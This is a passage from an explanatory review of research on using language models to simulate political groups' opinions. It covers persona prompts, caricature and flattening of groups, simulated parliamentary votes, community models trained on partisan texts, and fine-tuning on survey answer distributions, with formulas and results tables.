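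The totals came close to the official result, but the election took place before the cutoff of the models' training data, which may have included some information about the outcome. Neruda and colleagues assume only that many of the errors in the individual predictions cancel out, not that each prediction is accurate. For example, GPT-4.1 nano implausibly gave 61% of the respondents no chance of voting.

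### Too little variation among simulated people

In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT the traits of 7,530 ANES respondents and generated 30 simulated people for each. The simulated people rated their feelings towards groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 to 100. The average ratings looked similar to the real ones overall, but within each party they were often 10 to 20 points too extreme. Simulated Democrats were warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats.

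Neruda and colleagues, summarising this work, note that the simulated ratings also varied much less than real ones, and that nearly half of the statistical relationships between traits and ratings differed significantly from those in the human data. About a third of those that differed had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated ratings might therefore conclude, for example, that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel colder.

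Too little variation in simulated answers can also lead researchers to recruit too few people for a real survey. The number of people needed to detect a change is roughly proportional to (σ/d)², where σ is the spread of the answers and d is the size of the change. For a study of whether hostility between the parties had grown since 2012, σ was 31.4 and d was 7.8 in the human data, so (σ/d)² was about 16. In ChatGPT's answers, σ was 16.1 and d was 12.5, so (σ/d)² was about 1.7. A researcher who relied on the simulation would recruit about a tenth of the people needed.

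A prompt with only a person's politics was about as accurate as the full description, while one with only age, race, income and similar traits was far less accurate on politically charged groups. Much of a detailed backstory may therefore not improve accuracy. The same prompt also gave noticeably less extreme ratings in July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model, than it had in April.

Language models also show too little variety on non-political tasks. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared 34 models with people on a verbal fluency task, and no model showed the full range of human performance. Combining models didn't solve the problem. Simulated people from one model share the same knowledge, whatever traits the prompt gives them.

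### Caricature and flattening

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) devised a way to measure caricature in open-ended text. They had GPT-4 write as 15 kinds of people, including conservatives, liberals and moderates, with 100 outputs for each combination of persona and topic. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote about each topic as an unspecified "person", and as each persona with no topic.

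Their method has two steps. A classifier first tries to tell the persona's texts from those of the unspecified person. If it can't, there is no caricature. The researchers then find the words that distinguish the persona's texts without a topic from the unspecified person's texts about the topic, and use them to define a line between the two. If s is a text's average similarity to the persona end of this line, the exaggeration score is

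(s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

where s_topic and s_persona are the values for the two comparison texts. Suppose these are −0.1 and 0.3, and a simulated conservative's comments on health score 0.2. The result is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the comments are closer to a general statement of conservative identity than to an ordinary comment on health.

In simulated online forums, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores for exaggeration. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health, relationships and finance produced more of it than specific questions, perhaps because a vague prompt leaves the model with little to write about except the persona. Researchers can reduce exaggeration by asking narrower questions.

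The score doesn't compare the simulated texts with what real members of the group write. Some conservatives do bring politics into a discussion of health, and the score doesn't measure how many. The score can also miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women had low scores, although one wrote enthusiastically about a new vacuum cleaner when given no topic.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models misrepresented groups and portrayed their members as too alike. The researchers also warn that identity prompts can essentialise people, treating identity as if it determined what they think. The groups were demographic, so the results are only indirect evidence about parties. Much of the training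 text about a group comes from outsiders, which is a plausible cause of these errors for both demographic groups and parties. One response is to train a model on the group's own texts, as CommunityLM did.

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the differences within them. Suppose 70% of one party and 40% of another support a policy. If a model answers yes for every member of the first party and no for every member of the second, the gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 100, and the disagreement within each party disappears.

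### A test of faithful steering

A persona prompt that changes a model's answers hasn't necessarily made them more accurate. Wu and Bodhwani propose comparing the answers with the group's real ones, both without and with the prompt:

Δ_g = D(P₀, P_H^g) − D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)

Here P_H^g is the real distribution of answers in group g, P₀ is the model's distribution with no group named, P_{s=g} is its distribution when the prompt names the group, and D measures the distance between distributions. The steering gain, Δ_g, is positive if naming the group moves the model's distribution closer to the group's and negative if it moves it further away.

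The question about charging fossil fuel companies for climate damage shows how a large change in a model's answers can make them match a group's views less closely. Suppose a model supports the charge in 70% of its answers when the prompt names no group, and in 5% when told to answer as either kind of Republican in the table. The real figures come from the April 2026 survey of registered voters. D is total variation distance.

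| Group | Real support | Distance without the prompt | Distance with it | Steering gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal or moderate Republicans | 52% | 0.18 | 0.47 | −0.29 |
| Conservative Republicans | 25% | 0.45 | 0.20 | +0.25 |

The answers moved by 65 points in both cases, in the direction most people would expect of Republicans. This improved the estimate for conservative Republicans, but for liberal and moderate Republicans the model went from overestimating support by 18 points to underestimating it by 47.

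Evaluations should report the remaining distance along with the gain, because a model that starts far from a group can improve a lot and still be far away. Wu and Bodhwani add that the improvement should hold when the prompt is reworded. The prompt should also leave answers nearly unchanged on questions where the group barely differs from everyone else. A model that supports paying farmers to store carbon in the soil, but opposes it when prompted to answer as a Republican, would fail this check, since most Republicans support the idea.

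### Simulated votes in the European Parliament

Parliaments are useful for testing persona prompts because the public record shows how each member voted. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members in 47 important votes from 2024. The prompt gave a member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. It also included speeches from the debate, with the names of speakers and parties removed. The model then output a vote for the proposal, a vote against it or an abstention.

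The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weighted F1 score of 0.793 out of 1. Always voting in favour would score 0.666, because 77% of the real votes were in favour. With no persona, the model supported 43 of the 47 proposals, so the personas had an effect. The national party was the most useful trait.

The model did best on the centre-left Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew group and the Greens, and worst on groups towards the far left and far right. For these groups, it often got even the majority position wrong. It also almost never predicted an abstention, although about 6% of the real votes were abstentions. Members often abstain for strategic reasons, so the predictions leave out a real political choice.

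Most of the speeches supported the proposals, which might have pushed the model towards voting in favour. Kreutner and colleagues tested this by having a model rewrite each speech to argue the other side. The tendency to vote in favour disappeared, and the score of the version they tested fell from 0.772 to 0.753. The far-left and far-right personas became much more likely to vote against. The members and proposals were the same, so the simulated votes depended partly on which arguments the prompt presented.

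*Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) introduces EuroParlVote, a larger benchmark that links about 22,000 speeches to 969 votes. The model reads a member's speech from the debate and predicts how that member voted. Yang and colleagues left out abstentions and balanced the test set between votes for and against, so random guessing scores about 50%.

They found that models predicted centrist and left-leaning groups best. Adding the member's political group to the prompt helped most at the far left and far right, as one would expect if a model's default is near the centre and so furthest from those groups' views. But the outer groups still had the worst scores when Kreutner and colleagues named the group in their prompts.

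Without information about the member's gender, Llama 3.2 3B predicted votes correctly 67.1% of the time and Mistral Large 75.4%. By comparison, always predicting the group's usual vote, without reading anything, was correct 65.3% of the time. Predictions based on how the rest of the group voted on the same proposal were correct 88.3% of the time, although no forecaster could have that information in advance.

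Irrelevant labels also changed the predictions. On the same speeches, Mistral Large's accuracy was 77.8% when Yang and colleagues described every member as male and 70.6% when they described every member as female.

### Diversity within a Swiss party

Members of the same European Parliament group agree about 95% of the time in EuroParlVote, so these votes reveal little about disagreement within a group. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2026) used a finer measure, placing 225 members of the Swiss National Council on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left) based on 1,000 votes between 2015 and 2019. GPT-5 estimated each member's position from their name, party and party bloc.

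| Method | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5, three examples and a profile | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Average position of the member's party | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The profile summarised facts from parliamentary records, such as the member's committees and canton. Giving everyone in a party the party's average score produced an even higher correlation. The average had an unfair advantage because it used the members' real scores, but the comparison shows that a high correlation across a whole parliament is weak evidence that a model can distinguish members of one party.

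The model generally placed Social Democrats too far to the right, and its errors varied more for them than for any other party. For one member with a real score of 9.0, GPT-5 predicted 6.5 without the profile and 7.1 with it. Yuan and colleagues can't tell whether the model is biased about Social Democrats or whether these members' public roles give a different impression from their votes.

The prompt included an instruction not to rely only on the party label and a statement that members of one party can differ. This may have led GPT-5 to invent differences. Profiles made the estimates more accurate for the Liberals, Green Liberals and Centre, but less accurate for the Greens and the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

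### When labels exaggerate and profiles flatten

Chae and colleagues generated 300 respondents per country with each of three kinds of prompt, using four models and two questionnaires. Their measure of divergence between countries can detect both caricature and flattening.

| What the prompt described | Divergence between countries (100% = human level) |
|---|---|
| Only the country where the person was born and lives | 184–501% |
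| A one-line invented persona, expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
| A detailed profile with traits from a fixed list | 14–59% |

When the prompt named only a country, the models produced caricatures. All 300 respondents had the same prompt, so their answers probably clustered around the model's stereotype of the country. Detailed profiles produced more varied answers but almost erased the differences between countries, partly because Chae and colleagues drew the traits from the same list for every country. A simulated Indian and a simulated German could have the same beliefs and lifestyle and differ in little but the country's name.

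The same could happen with political parties. A prompt that says only "Republican" may produce a stereotype, while one that adds randomly chosen hobbies and personality traits may produce someone with no recognisable politics. This is a guess until somebody repeats the test with political groups. Argyle and colleagues avoided part of the problem by taking each combination of traits from a real respondent.

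### Newer models and richer profiles

Newer models do not clearly avoid these failures. When Chae and colleagues named only the country in the prompt, Llama 2, a model from 2023, exaggerated differences the least, at 184% and 265% on the two questionnaires. The much newer Qwen3.5 27B reached 439% and 501%. In Imam's study, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also barely improved on using the national figure for every group.

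Larger models may also play partisan roles more rigidly. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had models judge whether posts were harmful while playing personas from the edges of the political spectrum. In larger models, personas agreed more with others of the same ideology and less with those of a different one. The researchers didn't compare the personas with real partisans, so the larger models could be portraying partisans more accurately or exaggerating them more.

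In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff asked 2,000 American adults and a matched set of simulated people the same questions. They concluded that the simulation failed to reproduce human answers on both political and non-political topics. Verasight, which published the report, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Richer profiles help when the extra information comes from the person being simulated. Kreutner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Park and colleagues that used long interviews to build simulated versions of the participants. These matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But when Kreutner and colleagues replaced the short list of traits with a summary of each politician's Wikipedia article, the scores of the two larger models fell slightly. A long interview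 also costs far more than the survey answer it would replace.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues for continuing with simulations despite such problems because they can complement human data, for example by piloting large policy changes, and because real surveys also have faults, including cost and people who refuse to answer. This argument is reasonable when a later survey will catch the mistakes, but weaker as a case for publishing simulated answers as a group's opinion.

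### People whose views are unusual for their group

A quarter of conservative Republicans would charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage. A model that predicts "no" for every conservative Republican is right about 75% of individuals but underestimates the group's support by 25 points. A model that predicts "yes" at random a quarter of the time matches the group's level of support but is right about only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of individuals. Scoring persona prompts by individual accuracy, as in the voting studies, can therefore reward models that flatten differences within a group.

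Models are harder to steer towards an opinion that is unusual for a group, even when the prompt states that opinion. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that models were on average 9.7% less steerable towards incongruous personas, whose traits rarely occur together, than towards congruous ones. The effect was strongest for political personas. The paper attributes this to models overgeneralising from the demographic description. A user who asks for a conservative in favour of the damages charge may get an argument that drifts back towards the usual conservative position.

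Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, tried to correct this with extra training. They used Pew respondents whose opinions often differ from what their background suggests. One example is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal out of concern for the power grid. With a plain prompt, three small open models chose the person's real answer 27% to 29% of the time. Adding components trained to keep the persona stable over a conversation raised this to 38% to 41%. On politics, all three models started at 13.8%, and two rose to about 48%.

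These averages combine common and unusual opinions, so they don't show how much of the gain came from people with unusual opinions. Chu and colleagues also tested the models on new people but not on new questions. The models could have improved by learning the most common answer to each question, which would help predict typical respondents but not the activist who wants to keep coal.

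## What does a model learn from the texts a political group reads and writes?

A persona prompt depends on what a model already associates with a group, and much of that comes from text by outsiders. Researchers can instead train the model further on articles and posts from the group's own side to produce a community model, like the two partisan GPT-2 models in CommunityLM. This training changes a model's political answers, but there is much less evidence that the new answers match those of the group's members, because many tests use a questionnaire's scale or another model's judgement without asking the members themselves.

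### Six collections of political text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) studied how political text changes a model. They assembled six collections, with news articles and Reddit posts each divided into left, centre and right. They took the news articles from the POLITICS dataset and labelled each one with its outlet's AllSides rating. The left and right posts came from subreddits on existing lists of partisan communities. The "centre" posts came from subreddits that aren't about politics, so they are weak evidence of what moderates think. The researchers also removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful.

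They then continued training two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each collection. They measured the effect with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. It gives an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (liberal) to +10 (conservative). RoBERTa fills in missing words rather than writing replies, so they had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the total probability of words such as "agree" with that of words such as "disagree". GPT-2 wrote replies, and a separate program judged whether each one agreed with the statement.

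Training on left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. RoBERTa's social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most of the changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61. News moved its social score by 0.64 and its economic score by 0.90. Feng and colleagues suggest the two sources differ because news covers the economy more, while political arguments on social media focus on social issues.

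Training RoBERTa for longer on more text did not push it to the extremes of either scale. But when the researchers split the collections at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, the later texts usually moved models further from the centre than the earlier ones did.

These results show that models absorb political leanings from text, but nobody gave the Political Compass questionnaire to the Reddit users, so a score of −3.03 could be more liberal or less liberal than theirs. The method also favours clear opinions, because the researchers discarded replies that took no clear position and calculated scores from the rest. In a check of 110 written replies, 30 took no clear position.

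### Detecting hate speech and false claims

Feng and colleagues also tested whether political training affects other tasks. They trained four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa in the same way to detect hate speech. The table shows each model's scores out of 100 for hate speech against five groups.

| Earlier training | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Christians | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
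| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.7 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

The models trained on left-leaning text were slightly better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people. The right-leaning news model was best at detecting hatred of Christians and men, but the right-leaning Reddit model was worst at detecting hatred of men, so political leaning alone does not explain the pattern. The differences were also small, just over three points at most. The four models' overall accuracy on this dataset was within half a point of the original RoBERTa's.

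Political training had a larger effect on the detection of false claims. The original RoBERTa was 88.8% accurate, but accuracy fell to 87.8% after training on left-leaning Reddit posts and 86.0% after training on right-leaning ones. The models were also more likely to miss false claims from their own side. Those with left-leaning training correctly labelled Trump's claim of record crime as false, but labelled as true a false claim by Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, about water prices in Flint, Michigan. Models with right-leaning training did the opposite, and the original RoBERTa labelled both claims correctly.

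Combining the partisan models' predictions raised accuracy on false claims to 90.9%, compared with 88.6% for the best single one. The range of political perspectives may explain the gain, as Feng and colleagues argue, but combining several models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, and they did not test a combination of models with the same leaning.

### Modular Pluralism

The following year, a team with the same first author used the six collections to build a system that presents several viewpoints. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes six small community models, each trained on one collection, whose output a larger model such as ChatGPT uses when it responds. Developers don't have to retrain the larger model, and they can add a community by training one more small model.

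When a user asks a question q, each community model i writes a comment, mᵢ. What happens next depends on the kind of pluralism the developer wants:

- **Overton:** the larger model reads all the comments and summarises them in one answer.
- **Steerable:** the larger model selects the comment that best reflects a requested attribute, such as a party, and uses it to write an answer.
- **Distributional:** the larger model answers the question separately after reading each comment, which gives one distribution of answers, dᵢ, per community. The system then averages them:

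d = Σ wᵢ · dᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of community i, such as its share of the population, and the weights add up to one. Somebody has to choose these weights, and the choice can change the result.

Suppose there are three community models, for Democrats, independents and Republicans, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A user asks whether fossil fuel companies should pay for climate damage. After reading the three comments, the larger model answers yes with probabilities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The average is

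0.3 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.57

The average would be the same if the system caricatured the parties, with probabilities of 0.95 for Democrats and 0.15 for Republicans.

The procedure also makes caricature likely, because each distribution depends on a single comment. If the Republican model writes a comment against the charge, the larger model will probably answer no with high confidence, although many Republicans support the charge. Averaging the larger model's answers over many comments from each community model would preserve more of the disagreement within each community.

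### How well the community models worked

The researchers tested steering on OpinionQA, the benchmark of American survey questions. The table shows how often the larger model's most probable answer matched the most common answer among supporters of the party in the prompt.

| Method | Llama 2 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the party | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Naming the party and asking for diverse perspectives | 47.3% | 48.5% |
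| Consulting one community model, chosen in advance | 38.5% | 45.7% |
| Modular Pluralism | 54.1% | 54.0% |

Modular Pluralism beat the best alternative by 5.5 points on ChatGPT and 6.8 on Llama 2. It also did far better than choosing one community model in advance, which suggests that it helps to read all the comments before selecting one.

However, this accuracy measure covers only a group's most common answer. A model gets full credit for matching a majority of 52%, even if it gives that answer every time. The best alternative was also a weak comparison, because an instruction to reflect diverse perspectives isn't designed to make a model represent one party. A stronger comparison would be to predict the country's most common answer for every party, since it is often the party's most common answer too.

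In the distributional test, the system's answers were on average 14.9% closer to those of national populations than the alternatives' answers were. The improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), unsurprisingly, since the texts came mostly from American news and Reddit. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7%.

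The researchers also used a second program to check whether each of the community models' comments supported at least one sentence in the final answer. It found that 57.7% of comments from the Reddit models did, compared with 44.7% from the news models. These figures don't measure how well the answer covered the viewpoints that people hold. About a third of the answer's sentences had no support in any comment, so the larger model had added that material itself.

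Running seven models to answer one question is also slow and expensive. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this criticism and instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives. *VITAL* (2025) tests the original community models on health care questions, although they were trained on political news and Reddit posts.

### Candidates who state their own positions

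News articles and Reddit posts reveal opinions only indirectly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) uses texts in which people explain their own positions. Before Swiss elections, candidates for the national parliament can answer policy questions on smartvote, a website that recommends candidates to voters with similar answers. Candidates can add a comment to explain each answer. About 85% of them have a profile. The researchers obtained around 100,000 comments from the 2015, 2019 and 2023 elections.

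They trained Llama 3 8B to write a comment on an issue q as a member of party p in language l. Each training example pairs a real comment from that party with a comment on the same issue, in the same language, by a candidate from another party. The training method, ORPO, adds a penalty to the usual one for failing to predict the party's comment:

L = −log σ( log( odds(y_w) / odds(y_l) ) )

Here y_w is the comment from party p, y_l is the other party's comment, and σ is the function that converts log-odds into a probability. The penalty is 0.69 if the model considers both comments equally likely, and falls to 0.11 if the odds of the party's own comment are nine times those of the other party's. The model therefore learns what distinguishes the party from its rivals as well as what the party's candidates say.

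This penalty is poorly suited to issues on which parties agree. If candidates from two parties both support a policy for the same reason, the training still treats one party's comment as the wrong answer for the other. That could teach the model to produce differences between the parties that don't exist. Training only on pairs in which the candidates gave different yes-or-no answers would reduce this risk.

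Stammbach and colleagues kept 14 issues out of the training data to test the model on. One question was whether the state should do more for equal opportunities in education. ChatGPT's answer was yes for all four governing parties, while the trained model's answers differed by party. Its answer for the centre-right FDP was that schools are the responsibility of the cantons, and for the right-wing SVP that support for low-achieving pupils isn't the solution.

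This difference affects summaries too, because a summary can't recover differences between parties that are missing from the answers. GPT-4o's summary of the ChatGPT answers described broad agreement among the main parties on more state action, while its summary of the trained model's answers described disagreement over the role of the cantons and whether current support is sufficient.

The researchers used three measures on the 14 issues. One was the overlap between the words a model used for different parties. The trained model's overlap was 0.24, roughly half of ChatGPT's. Another was MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text and has a maximum of 1.

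| Model | MAUVE score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, no further training | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, trained only to predict the comments | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT with examples in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, trained with ORPO | 0.64 |

Both measures depend partly on style. Candidates write short, blunt comments, so a model that writes the same way can get a high MAUVE score even if it misstates the party's position.

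For the third measure, a Swiss political science graduate compared pairs of answers with real comments from the party and preferred the trained model's answer in about 60% of cases. This is the best evidence that the model learned the party's positions and not just its style. The graduate preferred the trained model's answer in 60% of the comparisons decided on accuracy but only 44% of those decided on nuance, so its answers were often more accurate but cruder. This evidence depends mainly on one reader, whose choices agreed only moderately with the research team's on a sample of 40.

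A party's candidates serve as the human reference here, but its voters may disagree with them. Candidates also write their comments to win votes, so they have reason to leave out unpopular opinions. Even so, each comment explains an answer its author chose, so it records a viewpoint more reliably than an article assigned its outlet's label.

### When a model selects or rewrites the texts

Posts on social media are often off-topic or badly written, so some researchers have a language model clean them up. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) started with posts from Truth Social for the right and from Democratic-leaning subreddits for the left. Llama 3 70B rated how well each post expressed the intended ideology, and the researchers kept those that fitted. Llama then wrote a question for each one, along with an answer from the intended side and an opposing answer. The researchers used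 these to train smaller models to prefer the answer from the intended side.

Filtering and replacing posts makes the training data more consistent but less like the group. A Truth Social user who criticises Republican policy might be a Republican with an unusual opinion, but the filter would remove the post for expressing the wrong ideology. The answers that replace the posts are Llama's imitations of conservatives and liberals. In one, the imagined conservative checks facts with Fox News, Breitbart and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Some conservatives do check facts this way, but the answer is close to a stereotype.

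Agiza and colleagues tested the models with the Political Compass and with prompts about Trump, Sanders, the Republican Party and the model's own ideology. GPT-4 scored the replies from 0 (left) to 20 (right). The scores moved in the intended direction, so the training does give a model a slant. But the researchers didn't compare the models' answers with those of Truth Social or Reddit users, so the test can't show whether the models represent either group.

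He, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, tested models on specific communities, but the correct answers also came from a model. GPT-4o read batches of 50 comments from each of five political subreddits, including r/Liberal, r/Conservative and r/NeutralPolitics, then wrote questions and each community's answers. The researchers trained a separate model for each subreddit on some of these questions and answers, and tested it on multiple-choice ones. The table shows how often the models matched GPT-4o's answers. Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

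| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 relevant comments in the prompt | 21.7% | 45.3% |
| Naming the subreddit in the prompt | 61.6% | 51.2% |
| Training on the community's answers | 60.2% | 58.8% |
| Training and naming the subreddit | 63.0% | 60.5% |

For Llama, naming the subreddit worked about as well as training. Training had a clear advantage for GPT-3.5, but that advantage disappeared on topics that were not in the training data. On those topics, combining training with naming the subreddit gave the best results for both models. Putting 300 comments in the prompt scored low partly because Llama had difficulty with long prompts, and many of its replies had nothing to do with the question.

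The test may overstate how well any of these methods represents a community. GPT-4o wrote both the training answers and the test answers, so a model could score well by learning GPT-4o's portrayal of r/Conservative. GPT-4o also had instructions to write questions on which the communities would differ, so the test leaves out much of what they agree on. He and colleagues had people check the answers, but acknowledge that giving each community one correct answer excludes members who hold minority views.

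### Matching a group's way of writing

A model trained on a community's texts can reproduce its anger and slang while getting its opinions wrong. Some evaluations deliberately measure language. For example, Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, assess models of online dieting communities on features such as emotional tone and toxicity. These measures are useful for studying how a community talks, but they don't establish whether a model represents its opinions accurately.

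*ParliaBench* (2025) evaluates 27,560 speeches written by language models, including models further trained on parliamentary debates. The training improved a measure of alignment with the speaker's party for four of the five models, but did not improve every measure of quality. The alignment measure compares numerical representations of texts, so, like MAUVE, it may give a high score to a speech that uses a party's usual vocabulary to argue for something the party opposes.

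### What a group reads

What people read may influence their opinions even if they never post. Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023), in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, trained models on the news that different audiences follow and tested them against surveys of those audiences. To study opinions about COVID-19, they trained a separate copy of BERT on a week of coronavirus articles from each of CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and NPR, the American public radio network.

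The researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word, such as "The coronavirus outbreak is a ___ threat to the health of the U.S. population". The score for an answer such as "minor" is its probability after training on the outlet's articles divided by its probability before. If training raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.15, the score is 1.5. They also counted synonyms, so the result depended less on the exact word.

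These scores correlated at 0.46 with the share of each audience that gave each answer in Pew surveys. The predictions were more accurate when more of the audience followed the news closely. However, the correlation reflects differences between questions as well as differences between audiences. Before any training on news, BERT made the same predictions for every audience, and these still correlated at 0.27 with the survey results. Part of the 0.46 may therefore come from predicting which answers are popular with all audiences.

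The method did much worse on consumer confidence, with a correlation of 0.10. The correlation was 0.38 for questions about how conditions in the country had changed, but negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed. Chu and colleagues reason that people judge their own finances from experience and the national economy partly from the news. The same probably applies to political questions. An outlet's coverage may predict its audience's views of a distant war better than their views of their local school.

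Partisan media may not explain what their own side supports. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) used language models to label television news episodes from 2013 to 2025. CNN and MSNBC criticised Republican positions more than they affirmed Democratic ones, while Fox News affirmed Republican positions much more than it attacked Democratic ones. A model trained on CNN and MSNBC might therefore learn many objections to Republican policies but few reasons for Democratic ones.

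### Votes from other members

A group's texts overrepresent the members who write most, but votes on Reddit also record the reactions of members who never write. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) uses these votes to test 17 models on 6,919 subreddits, most of which would not count as political groups. For each question, the model gets a post, about four replies and a profile of the community, and has to predict which reply the community liked best.

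DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate at predicting a community's preferences, at 40%, and GPT-4o got 39%. Random guessing would get about 25%. GPT-4o was much better at the reverse task, correctly identifying the community from its preferences 84% of the time. Models also did worse on communities with fewer subscribers, which are the ones that most need a community model.

Reddit votes are an imperfect reference for a community's views. Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against a comment, so a comment with 10 for and 5 against looks the same as one with 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei estimated the votes for and against each comment from the share of favourable votes on the whole post. Outsiders can also vote in many communities, and members may vote for a joke without agreeing with it.

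### Opinions that come from the model itself

Few groups discuss every issue, so a community model has to answer some questions its training texts don't cover, and those answers can be unpredictable. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trains models on preferences for southern or coastal American sports teams, then asks them to rate their support for various policies from 0 to 9. The more extreme replies included 0 for abortion from a coastal model and 9 for social welfare from a southern one, both contrary to the regions' political stereotypes. These are selected examples, but they show that a community model's political answers aren't necessarily based on anything the community wrote.

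The starting model also has political leanings. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base models from three families with their assistant versions. The base models' answers were near the political centre, while the assistants' were close to those of strong Democrats. The community models in Modular Pluralism were built on an assistant, Mistral 7B Instruct, so the right-leaning ones may have started further from their target than the left-leaning ones. Starting from a base model might avoid this, but the result would be hard to check with a survey. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites evidence that base models' answers depend too much on the wording of the prompt for surveys to measure their bias.

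Training on one group can also affect what a model says when the prompt doesn't name a group. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) calls this default collapse and finds it in models trained on the survey positions of a single group. A developer who wants one assistant for everyone would therefore need to keep community models separate, as Modular Pluralism does, or find a way to switch between viewpoints within one model.

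*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) shows how to switch viewpoints without further training. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. A randomly chosen Republican tweet lies further towards the Republican end than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. Strengthening or removing the activity along this direction while the model writes shifts its output politically. This takes much less computation than training a community model, but it relies on the same assumption about the source texts. The direction separates the language of politicians, so someone would still have to compare the resulting answers with those of voters.

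Future community models may also have less reliable texts to learn from. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) finds that political discussion on Reddit became more polarised after ChatGPT's release. If members use chatbots to help write their posts, a model trained on those posts will partly learn the chatbots' opinions and style.

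## Can a model learn group opinions from survey answers and ratings?

Researchers can train a model on a group's survey answers, or on its members' ratings of a chatbot's replies, instead of on the group's articles and posts. Training on survey answers brings models much closer to group opinion than persona prompts do, even on new questions. Ratings are harder to learn from, because the usual way of pooling them favours the majority.

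### Training on whole answer distributions

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduces SubPOP, a dataset built from American opinion polls. Its training set has 3,229 questions from 53 Pew surveys, none of which are in OpinionQA. For each question, it gives the distribution of answers in 22 groups, including Democrats, Republicans, liberals, moderates and conservatives, for a total of about 70,000 group-question pairs.

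For each pair, the prompt names the group and asks the question. Training then moves the model's probabilities for the answer letters towards the group's real shares by minimising the average KL divergence, KL(P_H ‖ P_M). Because the human shares come first, this loss heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to an answer that many members chose, which discourages it from erasing a minority within the group. For example, 25% of conservative Republicans support charging fossil fuel companies for climate damage. A model that puts their support at 5% gets a penalty of 0.225 (using natural logarithms), while one that puts it at 45% gets only 0.086, although both are 20 points off.

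The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and the groups' answers on 500 OpinionQA questions, so lower is better. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split over the options | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Naming the group | 0.173 | 0.170 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| Naming the group, with five example questions | 0.186 | 0.175 | 0.174 | 0.166 |
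| Training on SubPOP | 0.106 | 0.102 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Resampling the real respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

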